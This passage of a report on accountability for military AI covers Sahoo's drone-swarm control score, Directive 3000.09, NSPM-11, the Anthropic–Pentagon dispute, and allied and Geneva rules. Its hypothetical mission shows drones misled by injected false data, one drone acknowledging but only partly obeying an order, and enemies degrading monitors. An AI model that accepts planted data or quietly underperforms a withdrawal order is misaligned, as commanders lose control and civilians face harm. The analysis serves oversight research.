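| It gives its own evidence more weight than the operator's assessment | 1 minus the largest gap between their confidence levels | 0.58 |
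| Small steps add up to something nobody can undo | Unspent share of a budget for irreversible actions | 0.71 |
| The operator's picture of the agent is out of date | 1 minus the time since the last check-in, as a share of the maximum | 0.80 |
| One compromised agent sets off a loss of control over the group | Share of agents that respond and follow orders | 1.00 |

The overall "control quality score" is the lowest of the six:

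min(0.91, 0.67, 0.58, 0.71, 0.80, 1.00) = 0.58

Five minutes earlier, an enemy fed the drones false data about a valuable target, and three of them accepted it. The score fell from 0.92 to 0.64, which alerted the commander, who ordered all the drones to disregard the target. One acknowledged the order but moved only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere. With the score at 0.58, the framework restricts every drone to reversible actions, and software outside the agents enforces the restriction. The commander then resets the partly compliant drone's assessment of the target and excludes the false source. By the 45th minute, the score has risen to 0.86.

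The result depends heavily on who sets the targets. In the 28th minute, the drone's correction ratio of 0.4 gave a value of 0.67, which assumes a target of 0.6. At the start of the mission, a ratio of 0.92 gave a value of 0.92, which implies a target of 1. With a target of 1, the 28th-minute value and the overall score would both have been 0.40, on the edge of the level at which agents may do little more than hold their position.

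The belief measure also counts any disagreement with the operator as a loss of control, even if the operator is wrong. Suppose an agent at Minab had been 90% confident that the building was a school, while the operator's database put the chance at 5%. The gap of 0.85 would give a score of 0.15, and the agent would stop acting on its own. Stopping would be safe, but a reset might then erase the correct warning. The framework requires the agent to show its conflicting evidence, and a commander should have to record a reason for rejecting it before ordering a reset.

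Sahoo divides the work among five kinds of institution:

| Who | What they must notice | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Designs that let an agent absorb corrections | Logs of how agents read their orders, and restrictions agents cannot bypass |
| Procurement agencies | Failures in tests before purchase | The pass marks, and the decision to accept a system |
| Commanders | Alerts and missed check-ins during the mission | The budget for irreversible actions, and the response to alerts |
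| National regulators | Tests that are too easy | Standards, audits and enforcement after an incident |
| International bodies | Patterns in anonymised incident reports | Shared norms |

Any score below 0.6 triggers a mandatory review that assigns accountability to specific actors. In the river scenario, the review attributes the false data to the enemy but also finds that the certification test for corrections was too lenient. The procurement agency set the pass mark, so it should have to explain it, and the commander, who responded to each alert, should not be blamed. Dividing accountability this way is one of the framework's best features because it reaches people far from the mission. But some of the actors are institutions, so an army would still have to name a person in each row.

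The commander may have too much to monitor, since a group of eight drones has 41 values to watch, five for each drone and one for the group. Sahoo acknowledges this burden and suggests that AI could handle routine monitoring, which Davidovic objects to. An enemy could also deliberately lower the score to make the drones stop working, which Sahoo calls "denial-of-governance".

### What trials have yet to show

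Neither proposal has results from a trial. Blycha and colleagues are running simulations on a supercomputer to compare the harm that agents cause with and without AULA, but have not reported any figures. They describe AULA's ability to prevent certain failures as a design claim that still needs a formal specification. Sahoo's mission is hypothetical, and the six measures need calibration. For instance, the measure for misread orders requires a way to calculate the distance between two meanings, which the framework does not supply. Nobody has shown that a tired officer would understand the score or act on it in time.

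Researchers have begun work on such tests, as in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026). A useful exercise would recreate the afternoon at the bridge. Without warning, instructors would switch off the orchestrator, cut one sub-agent's link and plant a false message in another's data. They would time how long a named officer took to notice each fault, and count the actions agents took after the officer withdrew their authority. An investigator who had not been present would then try to identify the false message and the responsible officer from the records alone. Repeating the exercise with 10, 20 and 40 agents would show how many agents one officer can realistically answer for.

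## What do governments and armed forces require?

An army can run such an exercise voluntarily, but outsiders can count on it happening only if a rule requires it. The rules on military AI differ in strength. Treaties and statutes bind governments, and courts can sometimes apply them. A defence ministry's policy binds its own staff, but the ministry can rewrite or waive it. Declarations are not binding, although they may influence later law. The European Union's AI Act, the best-known general law on AI, exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

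Four requirements would improve accountability most: a named person who answers for the system, a record of each decision, a test before use, and a review after harm. Governments ask for tests much more often than for records or reviews.

### Directive 3000.09 and the software it leaves out

The American Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and also requires the services to test autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons under realistic conditions. If a weapon can't finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request instructions. AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in a database of AI rules, summarises the directive as requiring that people be able to intervene if the weapon starts to behave in unintended ways.

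Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior Pentagon officials twice, before development and again before fielding. Guns that defend ships and bases under an operator's supervision are exempt. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review but not the legal review.

The directive therefore doesn't ban autonomous weapons. A munition that finds and attacks launchers by itself could enter service if it passed both reviews. The software that labelled the captain's truck a "probable launcher" needs neither review, because the directive covers only weapon systems. Maven is presumably exempt too, as long as it only recommends targets.

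The phrase "appropriate levels" has also lacked a clear definition, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out. A flexible standard can apply to both a ship's gun and a drone over a city, but it gives an investigator no measure for showing that an officer exercised too little judgement.

### The order to rewrite the directive

President Trump ordered an update to the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and required a review every year after that. As the deadline approached, the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate* argued for hard-coding human control instead of refining definitions. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by early December. The memorandum also called for a classified annex,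 so part of the new policy may exist but not be public.

CSIS notes that the annual review is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. It could keep the rules current as the software changes. It would also make it more important to record which edition was in force at the time of a strike, because an officer might have followed the January text and later be questioned under the December one.

The memorandum makes commanders and heads of agencies "responsible and accountable" for meeting its obligations at every level of command. However, the obligations in that paragraph concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and Americans' privacy, not people killed in a strike abroad. Under a general clause at the end, the memorandum creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States in court.

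In an assessment for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Nguyen and Horowitz note that the memorandum places accountability in the military chain of command, not with outside regulators. This lets commanders stop a faulty system the same day, but the people who chose the system may also decide whether anyone did anything wrong.

Other parts of the memorandum could help an investigator. Suppliers must not be able to disable an AI system or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. That would rule out the unannounced overnight update that emptied the captain's target list. The memorandum also gave officials 120 days to propose standard methods for testing AI and to set up training on its capabilities and limits.

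### What Congress has added

Congress writes many of its rules for the Pentagon into the annual defence authorisation act. Section 1061 of the act for the 2026 fiscal year concerns waivers under Directive 3000.09. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, the section also adds legal reviews to an earlier provision on approving and deploying lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon can still grant waivers, but officials must disclose them to Congress, which makes them politically harder to grant.

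According to LawAI, a legal research group, the 2026 act also requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models that the Pentagon uses, and guidelines for buying future ones. This requirement could matter more for decision support than the directive does, because it applies to models whether or not they are part of a weapon. It could cover a model that summarises intelligence for a targeting officer, for example.

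Maven's new status as a formal programme also gives Congress a chance to scrutinise it, because such programmes normally have their own budget line. A committee that approves the money each year can ask how often the system's recommendations are wrong. But the new status does not make Maven a weapon system, so it does not require senior review under the directive.

The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in June 2026, in its draft of the act for 2027. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but says more about what systems must provide:

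- supervision by human operators, with a way to intervene or end the operation
- fail-safe mechanisms for returning to manual control
- enough monitoring data for the people in control
- records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets

The draft would also write the directive's review process into law, so that the Pentagon could no longer abolish it by itself. A central repository would collect records of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. AI could not decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, although the draft does not forbid its use in choosing nuclear targets.

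This committee draft is the only American text here that calls for both a record of how a system selected a target and a collection of what went wrong. But it binds nobody until Congress passes it and the president signs it. The draft also calls on the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, which would give the office responsible for realistic testing more systems to test. Yet the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

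The Pentagon is creating a command for its autonomous forces. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials plan to send the president their choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly working by 1 October. If Congress does not pass the necessary law, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo. The Senate committee also wants such a command, with responsibility for both doctrine and training. One four-star officer could then answer for how all the services instruct and supervise these machines. The approved mission concerns building affordable uncrewed forces quickly and "winning the cost exchange", and does not mention human judgement.

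### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring suppliers to let it use their AI models for "any lawful use". Anthropic, whose model Claude was part of Maven, refused to drop two restrictions from its contract. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, these covered mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

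Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's most advanced models were not reliable enough to power them. The Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any such model in an autonomous weapon, so this part of the dispute was more about future permission than current use.

The government treated the refusal as a threat to its supply. The Cove dates the order ending Anthropic's federal contract to 27 February. On 26 March, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, issued a preliminary injunction. On 8 April, an appeals court in Washington denied Anthropic's request for an emergency stay. Neither of these early rulings settled how far a supplier may limit an army's use of its product.

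The Pentagon's argument about authority is reasonable because voters can remove a government but not a company's board, and a commander needs to know that a tool will keep working during an operation. Anthropic's argument about reliability is also reasonable, since a manufacturer may know better than its customer where a product fails. If a supplier believes that its model will misidentify people, but its contract allows every lawful use, its only way to act on that belief is to stop selling.

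"Any lawful use" also leaves most of the practical limits to the customer. American law does not prohibit autonomous weapons, and the directive is a policy that the Pentagon can change. For decision support, the law requires feasible precautions but does not specify how often a recommendation may be wrong.

However, Anthropic's restrictions would not have filled that gap. They covered weapons that attack without a human, but Claude's reported role in the Iran campaign was to help officers find and rank targets. The main restrictions in both the company's contract and the Pentagon's directive applied to full autonomy, so both permitted software that only recommends targets.

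The June memorandum turned the government's position into a general rule. Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against its policies. They may grant exceptions of up to a year and must report each one to the White House within 30 days. According to Nguyen and Horowitz's assessment, the termination requirement is widely seen as a response to Anthropic.

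### Australia's Accountable Officer

Australia comes closest to requiring that a named person be accountable for military AI. Under policy settings that its defence department drew up in 2025, each AI-enabled function must have an Accountable Officer. Blycha and colleagues propose tying this post to a signed digital mandate. Because the requirement covers functions and not only weapons, someone would have to answer for software that labels trucks as well as for the munitions used against them.

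The policy published in March 2026 requires any use of AI to be lawful, follow the department's values and have controls proportionate to the risk. Lawful use includes conducting the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons.

An army author argues in The Cove that these principles do not yet amount to an operational standard. The officer at 2.47 am, who had ninety seconds to judge an ally's recommendation, knew that the strike had to be lawful but had no procedure for deciding whether the evidence was good enough. Australia's published doctrines on targeting and the law of armed conflict would be the natural places for such a procedure, but neither contains one.

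One proposed matrix combines five phases of targeting, three tempos and three roles for AI (supporting a decision, recommending one and carrying it out), giving 45 cells, each with its own procedure. Some cells would need little work, but to complete the matrix the army would have to decide, for example, whether a time-sensitive strike recommended by AI requires more checking than a planned one.

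Until such a matrix exists, units could try simpler routines. In one, the operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's name and any warning about the data, and the commander repeats each item before authorising the strike. If the unit records the exchange and keeps the recording, an investigator could check what the commander heard.

Another routine is a list of five questions for the legal officer. The first is whether evidence independent of the AI shows that the target is lawful, and the last is what the officer would ask with ten more seconds. In the scene at 2.47 the adviser had thirty seconds, or six seconds per question, so the list would be useful there mainly if it led the commander to wait.

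The author also suggests flagging a recommendation when the model's training data are unknown or the model has recently changed. A flag would require more documentation and could trigger a review afterwards, but it would not stop the strike. This helps investigators more than the people endangered by the strike, so a cautious army would also require new evidence before acting on some flagged recommendations.

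### When an ally supplies the recommendation

The Accountable Officer's position is hardest to sustain when the AI belongs to someone else. An Australian officer can answer for the decision to use an American recommendation, but an American team chose the data, tested the model and set the threshold. If that team shares no information about this work, Australia can still name an accountable officer, but the officer will not know enough to answer for how the recommendation was produced.

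The Cove compares the standards that an officer might meet in a coalition. The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", Britain "appropriate human oversight", and NATO "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The Cove treats these as variations on the same legal duties and says that, in practice, Australian commanders work to whichever standard the partner has built into the tool.

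The differences are in the procedures for applying the terms. Suppose an ally's software shows only targets with a confidence score above 0.8, but Australian rules require 0.95 for a building in a town. An Australian officer can apply the stricter rule if the software displays the score. If it displays only "approved for nomination", the officer cannot tell a score of 0.81 from 0.99, and the ally's threshold replaces Australia's without the Australian government agreeing to it.

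A legal review alone doesn't solve this problem. Australia's policy commits the department to a review when it acquires a system, but lawyers still debate whether decision support software needs another review after a supplier retrains or replaces the model. The author cites the dispute with Anthropic as a reason to settle this question, since it showed that an ally's supplier can change suddenly.

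### Britain and NATO

Britain's main rules are in *JSP 936*, a Ministry of Defence policy from November 2024 on making AI dependable. It applies to AI across defence, including software that only advises people, which is the main exclusion from the American directive. It also provides for the Responsible AI Senior Officers. The ministry's staff must follow the policy, but a civilian harmed by a strike could not sue solely because staff had breached it.

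The policy has to govern a much faster targeting process. Human Rights Watch describes Project ASGARD, a prototype British targeting system that the army tested during a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025. The army presented it as a way to shorten targeting from hours or days to minutes and to double its lethality. An exercise can show that messages travel faster, but it shows much less about how often the system would mistake a school for a barracks, unless the organisers include schools and know what each site actually is.

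In *Autonomous military targeting* (November 2026), Iain Overton of the British charity Action on Armed Violence criticises Britain's plans for autonomous targeting, raising concerns about human control and the Ministry of Defence's failure to record civilian harm. If that criticism is right, Britain has strong requirements at the beginning of a system's life but a weak one at the end, because a ministry that does not record civilian harm cannot tell whether a new targeting system increases it.

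NATO adopted six principles for AI in 2021 and revised them in 2024. They cover lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias reduction. They require "clear human responsibility", but each member decides which human is responsible and how to show it.

NATO's targeting doctrine has little to do with software, but it is more demanding than the alliance's AI principles because it names who holds authority and requires formal records. NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025, and its staff could apply these older requirements to Maven's recommendations without waiting for a new agreement. They would need to treat each recommendation as advice and record it as they would a legal adviser's.

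### What China has promised

China supports human control in general terms but defines the weapons it would prohibit very narrowly. Its 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks gave "unacceptable" autonomous weapons five characteristics: they are lethal, are not under human control at any point in the task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Other autonomous weapons may be acceptable if they remain under human control.

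If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable, the definition covers almost nothing an army would want to buy. A weapon with an off switch would fall outside the definition, even if nobody could use the switch in time. So would decision support software, because a person still gives the order.

The latest commitment is even less clear. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, as Voice of America reported that month. No written statement released after the talks contains this agreement. According to Catherine Thorbecke's December column *The AI arms race has a new front*, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", a broader aim that does not mention military decisions.

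A written version would have to define "involved", because the word covers both an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds and a general who sets a confidence threshold months before the strikes. There is a precedent for a written promise of this kind. In November 2024, the White House's account of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi recorded that both affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment was not legally binding either, but each side could at least cite it to the other.

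### Declarations and the exchanges of June 2026

The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. Under the declaration, senior officials should oversee the most serious uses of AI, engineers should document systems so that defence staff can audit them, and armed forces should train users and test systems throughout their life. The declaration covers military AI in general, including decision support. It has no inspectors and no penalties for states that ignore it.

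Human Rights Watch objects that this declaration and similar ones rely on an abstract language of "responsibility", which could obscure duties that states already have. For example, the declaration encourages states to review whether their systems are lawful, but parties to Additional Protocol I must already review every new weapon. Their governments could therefore present a required review as voluntary restraint.

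The declaration can still be useful where the protocol does not apply or leaves gaps. The United States is not a party to the protocol, and the protocol does not cover training people to use an AI system or keeping documents that an auditor can read.

Human Rights Watch wrote its briefing for informal exchanges that the UN General Assembly convened in Geneva in June 2026. The exchanges covered AI across the military domain, including the decision support systems that the talks on autonomous weapons leave out. States could compare practices but could not adopt rules.

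The organisation wants an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. The moratorium would last until states had ensured, among other things, that people can predict, explain and trace what these systems do, and that the pace of work does not exceed what users can take in. The organisation also warns that data from one war may be a poor test of a system meant for another, and that withdrawing a faulty system after it has been used against people is not an adequate safeguard.

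A moratorium would prevent more mistakes than a declaration, but the states that rely most on these systems have the least interest in accepting a moratorium. The request for common practices on testing, auditing and review after strikes is more likely to succeed, because armies could adopt them without giving up the software, and allies need them anyway to trust one another's recommendations.

### The weapons talks in Geneva

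States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. Its review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). A group of government experts will instead draft an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it should be binding.

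The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law covers these weapons. Most participating governments replied that the laws of war were not written for machines that choose targets. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the call for a binding protocol.

JURIST describes 98 states as supporting a binding instrument on autonomous weapons or being open to negotiating one. That is a weaker position than the campaign's headline suggests in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Even 127 supporters would not be enough, because the convention works by consensus and one objection can block a decision.

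The Swiss ambassador who presided called the result a "significant step forward". During the conference, the ICRC had urged states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act at once, and it regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate. The result is some progress, since the group now has to produce a text instead of only discussing one. But any protocol would still need consensus after 2028, and would then bind only the states that ratified it.

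A protocol would also probably not cover most of the cases that have caused concern so far. The talks cover only autonomous weapons, whereas Lavender and Maven recommend targets to people. A state could therefore obey even a strict protocol without changing how it uses systems like these.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Force | Named person | Record of decisions | Test before use | Review after harm |
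|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I | Binding on its parties | None specified | None specified | Legal review of new weapons | States must prosecute grave breaches |
| Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon policy; senior review can be waived | Senior officials approve some weapons | Technology must be auditable | Yes | Left to other rules |
| US Senate committee's draft | Proposal | Commanders and operators | Target selection data and logic | Yes | Repository of incidents |
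| Australia's policy | Departmental policy | Accountable Officer | No published operational standard | Legal review | No published operational standard |
| Britain's *JSP 936* | Ministry policy | Responsible AI Senior Officers | Documentation of systems | Yes | Depends on the ministry's records of harm |
| NATO's AI principles | Political commitment | "Clear human responsibility" | Traceability in general terms | Validation by NATO or its members | No specific provision |
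| *Political Declaration* | Non-binding | Senior officials oversee serious uses | Auditable documentation | Yes | No specific provision |

A system can meet the requirements in the testing column and still leave an investigator with little evidence. Engineers might document how they trained the captain's software, and officials might sign the results, without anyone saving what appeared on her screen. The Senate draft is the only entry that clearly requires reasons for the choice of a target.

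The named people also hold very different posts. A senior official who approves a weapon before it enters service can explain the test results but was not present at the strike, while a commander who was present may never have seen those results. A government that wants explanations of both the testing and the strike therefore has to name both people.

### Which rules has anyone enforced?

Armed forces have punished many soldiers for breaking the laws of war, but there is no known conviction over a strike chosen with the help of AI. No international inspector checks whether states meet their treaty duty to review new weapons. Each state reviews its own weapons and seldom publishes the results.

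Outsiders cannot tell how strictly the Pentagon applies its directive. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review process for any particular weapon. The reviews may have stopped or improved dangerous projects. Secrecy about a new weapon's abilities is understandable, but the Pentagon could publish how many weapons it reviewed, rejected and exempted each year without naming any of them.

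Some of the most effective enforcement comes from ordinary rules that do not mention AI, such as the Dutch requirement to report every engagement. To extend this requirement to AI, a government would only have to add the model's version, the recommendation and the saved screen to the report.

The Pentagon publicly enforced one AI rule in 2026, the requirement that suppliers accept any lawful use. It acted within weeks of Anthropic's refusal, and doing so hurt both sides considerably. By contrast, more than six months after the children died in the Minab strike, the inquiry had published no findings and named no one.
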